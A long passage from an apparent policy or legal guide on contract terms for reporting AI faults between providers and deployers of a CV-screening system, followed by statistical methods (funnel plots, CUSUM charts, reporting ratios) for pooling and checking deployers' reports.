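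The clauses give the supplier no right to check the public body's figures. A provider that needs accurate override counts should ask for that right, but a full audit of recruitment files would expose applicants' data and might reveal the employer's hiring plans. The contract could instead let the provider have an independent person recalculate the counts from the logs and report only whether they match the employer's figures.

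Audit rights also become impractical when a provider has many customers. If all 30 employers audited the CV screener's provider every year, a new audit would begin about every 12 days. DORA allows for this by letting the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients. The employers could commission one audit together and share the report.

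A confidentiality clause has to protect real secrets without blocking the reports. Many commercial contracts define everything the parties exchange as confidential, which could prevent the provider from telling the other 29 employers about a fault that one of them found. The contract should state that the following disclosures are always allowed:

- reports to authorities, and information the law requires either side to give affected persons
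- descriptions of faults to other deployers, without the reporting employer's name
- counts that the provider combines with those of other deployers
- technical details that a component supplier needs to correct a fault.

The exception for authorities is useful even though a contract cannot override a legal duty to report. Without it, an employee who has read only the confidentiality clause may not know this and may wait for a lawyer's permission to report.

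### Using the reports to retrain the system

A provider may be tempted to use override records as free training data. The law firm Bradley (2026) warns US government contractors that most AI platforms' standard terms do not prohibit training on customer data, and that many expressly claim the right to do so. The draft GSA clause it was discussing prohibited contractors from using the government's inputs and the system's outputs to train or improve AI models.

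A ban on using "inputs and outputs" may not cover a recruiter's decision to override the screener, which is arguably neither. The contract should therefore mention staff decisions separately.

A contract can also restrict the provider's use of data too much. Under the Commission's clauses, the supplier can use the public body's data sets only to perform the agreement, unless an annex states otherwise. With a clause like this, it could be unclear whether the CV screener's provider may use one employer's data to correct a fault for 29 others. The contract should expressly permit monitoring, fault investigation and testing, and cover retraining in a separate clause.

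Retraining on overrides can also make the system worse. In the earlier example, Employers A and B each had 84 recruiter overrides in a month, of which 60 were right at A and only four at B. If the provider treated all 168 as corrections, 104 of them, or 62 per cent, would train the model on a mistake. A sensible clause would allow retraining only on overrides that a second reviewer has confirmed, and only if the employer agrees.

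Data protection law also limits the clause. If a provider that handles CVs on an employer's behalf decides to train a model on them for its own purposes, it becomes responsible for that use under the GDPR. It would then need its own lawful basis, which the employer's signature on the contract does not supply.

### Protecting honest reports

An employer that reports a near miss gives the provider written evidence that something went wrong. The provider might use this evidence to blame the employer in a dispute or to charge the employer more. The contract can prevent both by stating that a report is not an admission of fault and that the provider may not rely on it to claim damages, terminate the contract or change the terms. The same protection should apply to the provider's fault notices, because otherwise its lawyers will make them too vague to use.

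The protection needs limits. If a manager deliberately used the screener to select employees for redundancy, the employer should not escape all consequences by reporting it afterwards. The clause could cover honest mistakes that the employer reports on time, and exclude deliberate misuse and concealment.

The clause binds only the two companies, so neither should rely on it to keep the report secret. A court hearing a rejected applicant's discrimination claim could still order the employer to produce the report, as the American court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict.

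The contract should also protect employees who report suspected faults. Article 87 of the AI Act extends EU whistleblower law to people who report infringements of the Act, but many anomalies are not infringements. Both companies should therefore promise not to punish anyone who reports in good faith, even if the system turns out to have worked correctly.

### From a reminder to suspension

Remedies for missing reports should begin with help, because a late report often means that the person who prepares it has left or the export function has failed. A *cure period* is the time a party has to put a breach right before more serious consequences follow. For the CV screener, the contract could provide for these steps:

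| Days after the deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 5 | The provider sends a reminder and offers technical help |
| 15 | A named manager on each side agrees on a date for the missing figures |
| 30 | The cure period ends and the employer loses a discount for reporting on time |
| 60 | The provider can have someone compile the figures at the employer's expense |
| 120 | The provider can end the contract after a transition period |

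The discount matters because few providers will sue or drop a paying customer over a missing report. If termination is the contract's only remedy, the provider has no remedy in practice, whereas it can easily leave a discount off the next invoice.

The table omits suspension because it would usually harm people who had no part in the reporting failure. Even the weak original version of Epic's sepsis model flagged about 17 patients a month at Michigan who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. If a provider switched off such a model over an overdue report, patients like these would lose those alerts. If a benefits office lost its system, applicants might wait weeks longer for money.

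Either side should be able to suspend the system when there is evidence that it presents a risk, and the cure period must not delay this. An employer that waited 30 days for the provider to correct a discriminatory screener would breach Article 26 once that article applies. The contract should also stop the licence fee during any suspension caused by the provider's fault. An employer that must pay for both the screener and 167 hours of manual reading has a strong reason to decide that the risk is not serious.

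In the United States, the June 2026 draft of the GSA clause required written notice and an opportunity to cure before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Any such clause should state the length of the cure period, since a right to cure is of little use if nobody knows how long it lasts. Will reports that the October version lets the government suspend use of the model at any time and limits the decommissioning costs a contractor pays after termination for cause to 25 per cent of the affected order.

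A customer can reasonably have an unlimited right to suspend because it bears most of the disruption itself, but a provider's right should be narrower. DORA requires contracts for critical or important functions to include a transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the customer moves to another supplier. A hospital should insist on the same, with an exception if continuing would be more dangerous than stopping.

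### When a deployer becomes a provider

The contract also needs to settle what happens if the deployer changes the system. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, whose full text appears in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, a deployer takes on all the duties of a provider in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. A staffing agency might offer the CV screener to its clients under its own brand. Here the agency and the original provider can agree to divide the duties differently.
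- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. An employer might retrain the screener on its own past decisions in a way that the provider's assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel department might set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants.

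Using the CV screener to choose people for redundancy is a harder case. The screener is already high-risk, so the third situation does not apply. The second requires a change to the system, and it is unclear whether a new use without technical change counts as one.

When a deployer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that status for that specific system but must help the new provider comply. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing. None of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid any duty to help the personnel department under this rule by adding one sentence to its terms. The department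 would then have all of a provider's duties but very little of the information needed to fulfil them.

Article 25 also requires information to pass only from the original provider to the new one. The new provider must monitor its own version, but the article does not require it to tell the original provider what it finds. The original provider could therefore stop receiving reports just when a customer begins using its technology in an unfamiliar way.

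A contract can prevent much of this. It should list the settings the employer can change freely, such as the cut-off score within a tested range. The employer should have to ask before making any other change, and the provider should have to answer within, say, ten working days. If the employer makes such a change and becomes a provider, both sides should keep exchanging anomaly reports about the parts they still share.

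### Chains of three or more organisations

The CV screener may depend on four organisations: the company that supplies the language model, the provider, the cloud platform that hosts the product, and the employer. Each has a contract with only one or two of the others, and any of them can fail to pass information on.

| Link | Does the AI Act require a written agreement? | Information to send towards the provider | Information the provider should send |
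|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier and provider | Yes | Version changes, known faults | Suspected faults in the model |
| Platform and provider | Probably, if hosting is part of the system | Outages, lost logs, changed settings | Which logs to keep and for how long |
| Employer and provider | No | Minimum report, anomalies | Updates, known faults |
| Platform and employer, if the employer rents the platform | No | Logs and telemetry, with the employer's permission | Same as above |

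Article 25(4) requires a provider and the suppliers of models, tools, services or components for its system to specify, by agreement, the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. The Act does not provide for such terms in contracts between providers and deployers, where they would be just as useful.

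The July 2026 amendment made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now also for slightly larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million. Because Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, these fines cannot apply before December 2027.

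The new provision may also leave out companies that only rent out servers. It refers to the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. The maker of a general-purpose model is a provider, but a company that only rents out servers does not clearly fit any of these categories. If it refused to release logs, the provider of the high-risk system would have to rely on the contract.

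If the model supplier, the provider and the platform each have five working days to pass on a fault notice, it can take 15 working days to reach the employer. The contracts should require the provider to notify employers directly and set one time limit for the notice to get from the model supplier to the employer. They should also let the provider send the model supplier a description of a fault, along with an invented CV that reproduces it. Otherwise the employer's confidentiality clause could prevent the model supplier, the only company able to correct the model, from learning about the fault.

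A common way to bind a chain of contractors is a *flow-down clause*, which obliges the main contractor to impose certain duties on its subcontractors. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft of the GSA clause would have applied to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, some of which might have no contract with the government. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the obligations unworkable for developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without the developer necessarily knowing who they are.

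In October GSA narrowed the rule to subcontractors that handle government data. That suits the clause's main purpose, which is protecting data, but it would work poorly for reporting faults. A hosting platform that stores CVs would have reporting duties, while the developer of a downloaded model that misreads foreign qualifications would have none. This matters less for changes to the model, because a developer cannot silently change a copy that someone else has downloaded. But the provider would have no right to be told about faults that other users discover.

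Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires a written agreement between a provider and its suppliers. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but not of general-purpose models. A provider that downloads an open-source general-purpose model apparently still needs a written agreement with the developer, even if the two have never dealt with each other. The only document between them may be a standard licence in which the developer promises nothing. The Commission's forthcoming guidelines on Article 25 could usefully explain whether such a licence is enough.

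### Can the weaker party get these terms?

The main objection to relying on contracts is that the stronger party writes them. An employer that accounts for a thirtieth of the provider's business is unlikely to win much in a negotiation. A provider that depends on a large technology company's model is similarly weak when it negotiates with that company. The people the system harms take no part in the negotiation and normally cannot enforce the contract.

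The available evidence partly supports this. Bradley's account of standard terms suggests that AI companies often reserve rights over customers' data unless someone objects, though this is a law firm's impression rather than a count of contracts. Most of the model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined also have terms that could discourage independent testing. A small company usually has to accept such terms or choose another product.

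Even the US government has had to compromise on its contract terms. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to the revised GSA draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA had already dropped an earlier demand for a licence to use contractors' systems for any lawful government purpose. In October it also narrowed the flow-down rule, much as Nvidia had asked, but kept the seven-day notice of harmful changes and the right to suspend. Large suppliers seem to resist terms that affect their ownership or whole supply chain more strongly than requirements to share information.

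Bargaining power does not explain every bad contract. Rite Aid was a national chain, yet it accepted a contract that left it with all the risk of misidentification. The Commission's model clauses, written by the buyer's side, gave the supplier almost no right to information about use. A large hospital group could dictate equally one-sided terms to a small AI company, which would then struggle to monitor its own product.

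Standard clauses are one option for small buyers, who can point to an official text instead of paying a lawyer to write one. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes the EU clauses as rapidly becoming a source of best practice for private contracts as well. But companies that copy the clauses will also copy their limited duty to report back. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the 2025 update as very minor and its commentary as not particularly helpful in explaining how to combine the clauses with the rest of a contract. A general confidentiality clause elsewhere in the contract could override a reporting duty, so the parties should state that the reporting clauses take precedence.

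Compulsory terms help more than voluntary ones. A bank can tell a supplier that DORA forbids it to sign without audit rights, and the supplier knows that every other bank in the EU will say the same. An employer that wants reports about a CV screener has no such law to cite. The EU's Data Act offers some protection, since unfair terms on data access and use do not bind a company if another company imposed them unilaterally. But the Act can only remove an unfair term, so the employer would still have no clause requiring the supplier to report.

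Joint purchasing increases employers' bargaining power more directly. If 12 of the 30 employers negotiated together, they would represent about 40 per cent of the provider's business instead of 3 per cent each. They could also agree on one report format, which would save the provider work. Public bodies can negotiate jointly fairly easily through central purchasing agencies. Private employers that compete with each other would need advice on competition law first, and should discuss only the contract terms, not their hiring plans or pay.

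None of these measures gives a rejected applicant any rights. The two claims that survived in the nH Predict lawsuit rested on patients' own insurance contracts, and a job applicant has no equivalent contract with the employer or the provider. But a contract between two companies can give outsiders enforceable rights, as the EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad do by letting the people whose data is sent enforce many of the terms against both companies. The CV screener's contract could similarly give applicants the right to have a decision rechecked after a fault notice. Few companies will volunteer for this, so a law or a public buyer would probably have to require it.

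The hardest case is when two equally strong companies both prefer not to know. Neither will enforce even a well-written reporting clause. An authority would then have to apply pressure by enforcing the provider's own monitoring duty, once that duty applies.

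## Combining the reports of many deployers

An employer that receives two more complaints than usual learns almost nothing from them, but if 30 employers using the same CV screener each receive two more, something has very probably changed. Only the provider can discover this, because no other organisation receives all 30 reports.

Suppose an update raises complaints by half, so that each employer gets six a month instead of four. If people complain independently of each other, the counts roughly follow a *Poisson distribution*, in which the standard deviation (the typical size of a chance variation) is the square root of the expected number. The provider can therefore calculate how unusual a count is:

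> Standard deviations above normal = (observed − expected) ÷ √expected

For one employer, the result is (6 − 4) ÷ √4, or 1 standard deviation above normal. Chance alone would produce six or more complaints in about 21 per cent of months, so the employer has no reason to suspect the update. Across all 30 employers, the provider expects 120 complaints and receives 180, which is about 5.5 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce a total that high less than once in a million months.

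The provider would have to wait three months for these figures if employers report complaints only after 90 days. It could instead ask for the number that arrive within 30 days of a decision. If half of all complaints arrive that soon, the provider would expect 60 complaints and receive 90, which is still 3.9 standard deviations above normal.

### When the total looks normal

Pooling reports can also hide a fault. Suppose the update causes trouble only where employers have turned on the setting that favours unbroken employment, and six of the 30 have done so. The total then rises from 120 to 132, an increase of about 1.1 standard deviations. A total at least that high would occur by chance about one month in seven.

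Among the six employers, however, there are 36 complaints where 24 were expected, an excess of about 2.4 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess at least this large about one month in 75. That justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a fault, especially if the provider has compared many settings. A second month like it would bring the group to 72 complaints where 48 were expected, an excess of 3.5 standard deviations. It would take ten such months for the total across all 30 employers to provide equally strong evidence.

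The provider can separate the six employers from the rest only if every report states the version and configuration. Similarly, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, advises hospitals to record details such as the scanner's manufacturer, because a change of equipment can make an AI model less accurate.

COVID-19 vaccination shows what can happen without such a split. Early in the campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, only a later analysis of reports to the US vaccine database showed that the problem appeared to be limited to younger men. The paper argues that analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had divided the reports by demographic group from the start.

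### Funnel plots: comparing deployers of different sizes

If one employer overrides 12 of 200 recommendations and another overrides 120 of 2,000, both have an override rate of 6 per cent, but the second rate is much less likely to be due to chance. A *funnel plot* takes account of this difference. In *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004), the statistician David Spiegelhalter recommended it for comparing institutions such as hospitals.

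The provider first divides all overrides by all reviewed recommendations to get the pooled rate *p*, here 4.2 per cent. It then calculates limits for each number of recommendations *n*:

> Limits = *p* ± *k* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Chance alone would put about one employer in 20 outside the limits with *k* set at 2, and about one in 370 with *k* set at 3. Finally, the provider plots each employer's rate against its number of recommendations. The limits narrow as that number grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

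| Recommendations reviewed | Limits with *k* = 2 | Limits with *k* = 3 | A rate of 6% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.4–7.0% | 0–8.5% | Ordinary |
| 2,000 | 3.3–5.1% | 2.9–5.5% | Outside both |
| 20,000 | 3.9–4.5% | 3.8–4.6% | Far outside both |

These limits assume that all employers would have the same override rate if chance played no part. In practice employers differ, so too many of them fall outside, a problem statisticians call *overdispersion*. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe two corrections used by England's hospital regulator. One multiplies the width of the limits by a factor estimated from the data. The other, which they generally recommend, adds a fixed allowance *τ* for lasting differences between institutions:

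> Limits = *p* ± *k* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *τ*²)

If employers' true rates typically differ from the average by one percentage point, the outer limits for an employer with 20,000 recommendations widen to 1.2 and 7.2 per cent. The provider would then no longer investigate that employer for a rate of 4.7 per cent.

Wider limits also make real problems easier to miss. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units between 2013 and 2023, found that systematic differences may remain among units inside the limits. Results also depend on the method. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) applied several methods to heart surgery at 41 British hospitals. The methods identified three outliers in total, but only one was identified by every method. A provider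 should therefore ask questions when a deployer falls outside the funnel, but take only weak reassurance when one falls inside it. Employer B, for example, would be exactly in the middle even though its recruiters overrode recommendations almost at random.

### Cumulative-sum charts: detecting a change over time

A funnel plot of a whole year's data can hide a recent change. If an employer's override rate is 4.2 per cent for 11 months and falls to 2 per cent in the twelfth, the annual figure is still 4.0 per cent, well inside the limits. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, warn about this kind of delay in detecting changes when monitoring surgeons.

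A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from month to month. E. S. Page introduced the method for factories in 1954, and *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, explains a later version for counts. To use it for one employer's complaints, the provider chooses a normal level (four a month) and a higher level that it wants to detect (six). From these it calculates an allowance *k*:

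> *k* = (6 − 4) ÷ ln(6 ÷ 4) = 4.9, rounded to 5

Each month, the provider adds the number of complaints to a running total and subtracts the allowance. If the result is negative, it resets the total to zero, so that a quiet year cannot cancel out a bad month:

> New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + complaints − *k*)

The provider investigates when the total exceeds a limit, here 10. In this example, the update arrives at the start of month 2:

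| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 4 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 11 |

The total passes the limit in month 8, although no single month looks alarming. A simple chart that plots each month separately, with a limit three standard deviations above normal, would signal a problem only if there were more than ten complaints in one month.

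According to the textbook, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 422 months and takes 9.7 months on average to detect a rise from four to six complaints a month, compared with 23.5 months for the simple chart. The simple chart is slightly faster at detecting a jump to ten complaints a month, so it is worth running both. Even 9.7 months is too long to leave a fault in place, but the provider can shorten the delay by charting the combined complaints of employers with the same configuration.

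Researchers have begun to apply CUSUM charts to AI. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used them on simulated batches of data to detect drift affecting particular groups of patients, and notes that a more sensitive chart finds drift sooner but raises more false alarms. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) used a CUSUM to check whether a model's stated probabilities still matched what happened. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that this kind of monitoring should be routine for health AI. The methods in these papers track a model's data or accuracy, not overrides and complaints from many deployers. The best evidence for pooling such reports still comes from hospital regulation and drug safety.

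### Disproportionality ratios: finding an unusual kind of complaint

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects but often don't know how many people took the drug, so they cannot calculate a rate. They can instead check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed this approach in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, using the UK's database of suspected drug reactions.

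The provider of the CV screener could use it to investigate the 132 complaints from the earlier example. Suppose they divide like this:

| | About career breaks | About anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting on (6 employers) | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Setting off (24 employers) | 8 | 88 | 96 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the share of complaints about career breaks in the first group by the share in the second:

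> PRR = (12 ÷ 36) ÷ (8 ÷ 96) = 4

Career breaks are therefore four times as prominent in complaints where the setting is on. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty due to chance, runs from about 1.8 to 9.0. A study in the catalogue of EMA, the EU's medicines agency, counted a result as a signal if the lower end of this interval was above 1 and there were at least three reports. The complaints about career breaks meet both criteria.

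A similar measure, the *reporting odds ratio*, divides the product of the numbers on one diagonal of the table by the product of the other two. Here that is (12 × 88) ÷ (24 × 8), or 5.5. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) used this ratio to look for drugs linked to a severe form of muscle damage, and required more than 100 reports before counting a signal. Most providers of high-risk AI will not have that many reports of one fault, so they will have to accept more uncertainty.

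Disproportionality ratios are useful for pooled complaints because they don't change when deployers under-record every subject by the same proportion. If the six employers recorded only half of their complaints on every subject, the provider would receive six about career breaks and 12 about other things, and the PRR would still be 4.

The ratios also have serious weaknesses. If a fault doubled every kind of complaint, the shares, and therefore the PRR, would not change. An unrelated problem can mask a signal. If a broken application form caused another 36 complaints at the six employers, the PRR would fall to 2 and the lower end of its interval would drop below 1. *Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* (Dauner, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes masking as a risk when analysts treat all reports alike, and suggests analysing subgroups separately.

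Small counts can also produce very large ratios. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) points out that one report where analysts expected 0.001 gives a ratio of 1,000, and so do 100 reports where they expected 0.1. The single report could easily be a coincidence.

Most signals don't reveal a new danger. Of the 481 that Evans and colleagues found in reports from 1996 to 1998, 70 per cent were known side effects, 13 per cent were probably due to the patient's illness, and only 17 per cent needed further evaluation. Finding known side effects is still encouraging, because it shows that the method can detect real problems.

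### Differences between deployers that have other causes

A difference between two employers may come from their applicants, their policies or how they keep records. Statisticians call this *confounding*, and it can make good performance look bad.

*Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes a British heart surgery centre where, on an ordinary CUSUM chart, trainee surgeons seemed much better than their colleagues and one experienced surgeon seemed much worse. But the trainees received easier cases, and a senior surgeon took over when an operation went badly. Patients' estimated risk of death ranged from 2.5 to 86 per cent. Both signals disappeared once the researchers adjusted for each patient's risk.

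The provider can adjust complaint counts in a similar way. Suppose nursing jobs usually produce three complaints per 1,000 decisions and office jobs one per 1,000. An employer with 1,500 nursing and 500 office applicants should expect five complaints, while one with 500 nursing and 1,500 office applicants should expect three. If both receive six, the first is close to its expected number and the second has twice as many as expected.

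Adjustment can hide a real fault as well as remove confounding. If nurses complain more because the screener misreads nursing qualifications, a provider that treats their higher rate as normal will miss the error. The provider should therefore adjust only for differences that the screener could not have caused, or look at the unadjusted figures as well.

One employer may count every unhappy email as a complaint, while another counts only letters. Comparing each employer with its own past removes this difference if its recording habits stay the same. This comparison cannot reveal a fault that has existed since the employer installed the system. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend comparing an institution with both its own past and its peers.

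Unlike hospital regulators, a provider controls when each customer gets an update. It could install the new version at 15 randomly chosen employers and wait a month before updating the rest. If complaints rise from 60 to 90 in the first group and stay near 60 in the second, a newspaper article about AI in hiring probably didn't cause the increase, because it would have affected both groups. Updating in stages also limits the number of people a faulty update can harm.

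### False alarms

If the provider checks five figures for each of 30 employers every month, it makes 1,800 comparisons a year. Chance alone would cause about 90 false alarms with limits at two standard deviations, and about five with limits at three. Staff who have investigated dozens of false alarms may stop taking them seriously, much like clinicians who receive too many sepsis alerts.

The most important measure is the share of alarms that are false, known as the *false discovery rate*. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a comparison of infection rates in which 16 of 168 English hospital organisations fell outside the 95 per cent limits. Chance alone would have put about eight there, so roughly half of the apparent outliers could have been false alarms.

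England's regulator had a far larger problem, with about 200,000 possible charts of hospital deaths. It found that investigating only results with a probability of about one in 1,000 generally kept false alarms below 10 per cent of all alarms. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Between August 2007 and July 2008 there were 85 alerts, including some from a separate university system. The regulator checked them for data errors and differences between patients, then took up 42 with the hospitals.

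The provider of the CV screener could use the same threshold for routine figures and a lower one for possible discrimination or physical harm. It should first check whether a signal has an innocent cause, and follow the escalation procedure if it finds none.

An innocent explanation for an alert can also be wrong. Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, set off repeated alerts from mid-2007 and blamed the way it coded its records. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths and a series of organisational failures. An employer that attributes every alert to errors in its spreadsheet should therefore have to show the provider some evidence.

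### Missing reports

A deployer with a serious problem may be too busy to report, or may not want to. Suppose three of the six affected employers send nothing. The other three report 18 complaints, and the 24 unaffected employers report 96. The provider could conclude that complaints had fallen from 120 to 114, when they had actually risen to 132.

The provider should compare the 114 complaints with the 108 it would expect from the 27 employers that reported. This removes the false improvement, but the evidence from the employers that did not report is still missing. The affected group now shows 18 complaints against an expected 12, an excess of 1.7 standard deviations instead of 2.4. The provider should state how many deployers each pooled figure covers and recalculate the figure when late reports arrive.

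Applicants also differ in their willingness to complain. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* describes several ways to handle this, such as assuming a limit on how much reporting rates can vary or verifying a subset of reports. The provider could apply the first by working out how large a change in reporting rates would be enough to produce a rise in complaints on its own. A 50 per cent rise could mean only that applicants had become one and a half times as likely to complain, which is plausible if employers have just introduced an easier form. A fivefold rise would be much harder to explain that way.

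### Providers with few customers

Pooling does little for a provider with two customers. It would expect eight complaints a month and receive 12 after the faulty update, which chance would produce about one month in nine. The number of expected events it needs before a rise reaches three standard deviations is

> Events needed = (3 ÷ proportional rise)²

Detecting a 50 per cent rise requires 36 complaints. A provider with 30 such employers expects that many in just over a week, while a provider with two needs four and a half months. Detecting a 10 per cent rise requires 900 complaints, which would take the larger provider seven and a half months and the smaller one more than nine years.

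A small provider will learn more from reading each complaint and running fixed test cases than from statistics. Large providers need these checks too. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think user complaints and serious events are unlikely to be enough to monitor generative AI in health, and also recommend proactive monitoring.

Small deployers pose a similar problem. Pavlou and colleagues note that the usual approximations may fail when an institution has few events, and that analysts may have to exclude it. The provider could instead pool its small employers by configuration, so that their applicants still count.

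### What the provider should send back

After each reporting round, the provider should send every deployer:

- its own figures beside the pooled rate for the same version and a similar configuration
- the normal range for a deployer of its size
- the number of deployers that reported
- any unexplained change that the provider is investigating.

The employer with six complaints would then learn that the total had risen from 120 to 180 since the update. It could recheck its recent rejections without waiting for the provider to find the cause.

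The provider should not rank its customers, because one of 30 employers will always be last, even if they all perform equally well. It should also avoid presenting the average override rate as a target. Sharing common reasons for overrides is more useful. If recruiters elsewhere often correct the screener's reading of foreign degrees, an employer whose recruiters never do so can check why.

Pooled figures can reveal one deployer's data to another. If a provider has only two deployers, each can subtract its own complaints from the total to get the other's. A reasonable rule is to publish a pooled figure only if it covers at least five deployers and none of them accounts for most of it. A provider that cannot meet this rule can still describe faults without giving numbers.

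Deployers also need to know what the provider changed as a result. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that findings from monitoring must influence the next version of the model or product. A short note such as "version 4.4 corrects the career-break fault that six employers reported" would show recruiters that their reports were useful.

### Pooling across providers

Some faults affect the products of several companies. Suppose ten small providers build CV screeners on the same language model, and each supplies three employers. If a change to the model raises complaints by half, each provider receives 18 complaints instead of the expected 12, an excess of only 1.7 standard deviations. Together they receive 180 instead of 120, but none of them has the total.

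Medicine already has organisations that combine such reports. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, a database of suspected side effects, and regularly screens it using the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The American College of Radiology, a professional society, has taken on a similar role. It recently launched ASSESS-AI, which aims to collect data on how AI products perform in use, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

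Collecting reports in one place is not enough, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database shows. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* explains that the bureau concentrates on individual cases. It forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Academic researchers have found troubling patterns in the same data, but according to the paper, no enforcement action or legislation is known to have resulted from analysing the complaints together.

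The paper also compares providers and outside organisations as possible operators of a pool. A provider knows when it released each update and can correct the system, but it may ignore unwelcome results. An outside organisation knows only what is in the reports and cannot change the product, though it can apply public or legal pressure. An outside pool would therefore need the providers' version histories to be of much use.

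There are good reasons not to put every routine report into a public authority's database. Deployers may record fewer complaints if they think the figures could lead to a fine. The authority would also receive figures from products too different to compare sensibly. Competing providers would need legal advice before sharing figures that reveal their customers or sales.

The most practical arrangement is probably a separate pool of reports for each use, such as hiring or sepsis prediction, run by a professional or industry body. Providers would send counts to that body by version, configuration and underlying model, without naming their customers. The body would publish its methods and pass strong signals to the market surveillance authority, so that its members could not quietly ignore them. The authority should run its own pool for serious incidents, which the AI Act requires providers to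 report to authorities once those duties apply.

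## Checking that the reports are complete and that reporting works

A provider that pools reports from 30 employers can still draw the wrong conclusions if the reports are incomplete or inaccurate. An employer may count only the complaints that reached one mailbox, or copy last month's figures because nobody had time to collect new ones. The provider will notice if a report is missing but may not notice if its figures are wrong. Someone therefore has to check each report against records that were not produced by the person who filled it in.

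### Comparing reports with other records

The cheapest check relies on the fact that every recommendation the CV screener makes must end up somewhere:

> Undecided at the start of the month + new recommendations = decided + withdrawn + undecided at the end

Suppose 310 applications were undecided on 1 March and the screener's log contains 2,050 new recommendations for that month. If 20 applicants withdrew and 340 applications were still undecided on 31 March, recruiters must have decided 2,000. An employer that reports 1,850 decisions has left out 150, perhaps because one department keeps its own spreadsheet.

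The log omits overrides that recruiters made outside the screener, but an auditor can find them by comparing the log with the employer's interview calendar. If the employer reports that recruiters advanced 70 applicants whom the screener would have rejected, and the calendar lists interviews with 95 such applicants, at least 25 overrides are missing from the report.

Complaints have no automatic log. An auditor can instead search the employer's emails and letters for complaints and see how many of them are also in the complaints register. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way:

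> Estimated total = complaints in the register × complaints found in the search ÷ complaints on both lists

If the register contains 40 complaints for the year, the search finds 25, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100, and the employer would have recorded only 40 per cent of its complaints. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a complaint more likely to be on the other. But a long and angry letter is probably easier to find and more likely to be in the register, so the true total may be above 100.

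An auditor should also trace a random sample of cases from the original files to the monthly totals. Checking only the reported overrides against their files would not reveal any that the employer left out.

### Implausible figures

A zero may be true, or it may mean that nobody counted. The provider can calculate how likely a true zero is:

> Probability of no events = e^(−expected number)

An employer that normally receives four complaints a month has a 1.8 per cent chance of a month without any, and about a six in a million chance of a whole quarter without any. A small employer with 100 recommendations a month would average only 2.4 complaints a year, so it has a 9 per cent chance of a year without complaints. The provider should accept a report of no complaints for the year from one small employer. But if 15 of its 20 small employers reported none all year, when about two would be expected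 to by chance, most of those 15 are probably not recording complaints.

This check depends on a realistic expected number. If every employer records only half of its complaints, the provider's expected number will be too low, and no employer will stand out.

Figures can also be too regular. If an employer averages 84 overrides a month, the monthly count should vary by about nine in either direction. If the employer reports between 82 and 86 every month for a year, somebody is almost certainly copying or estimating the figures.

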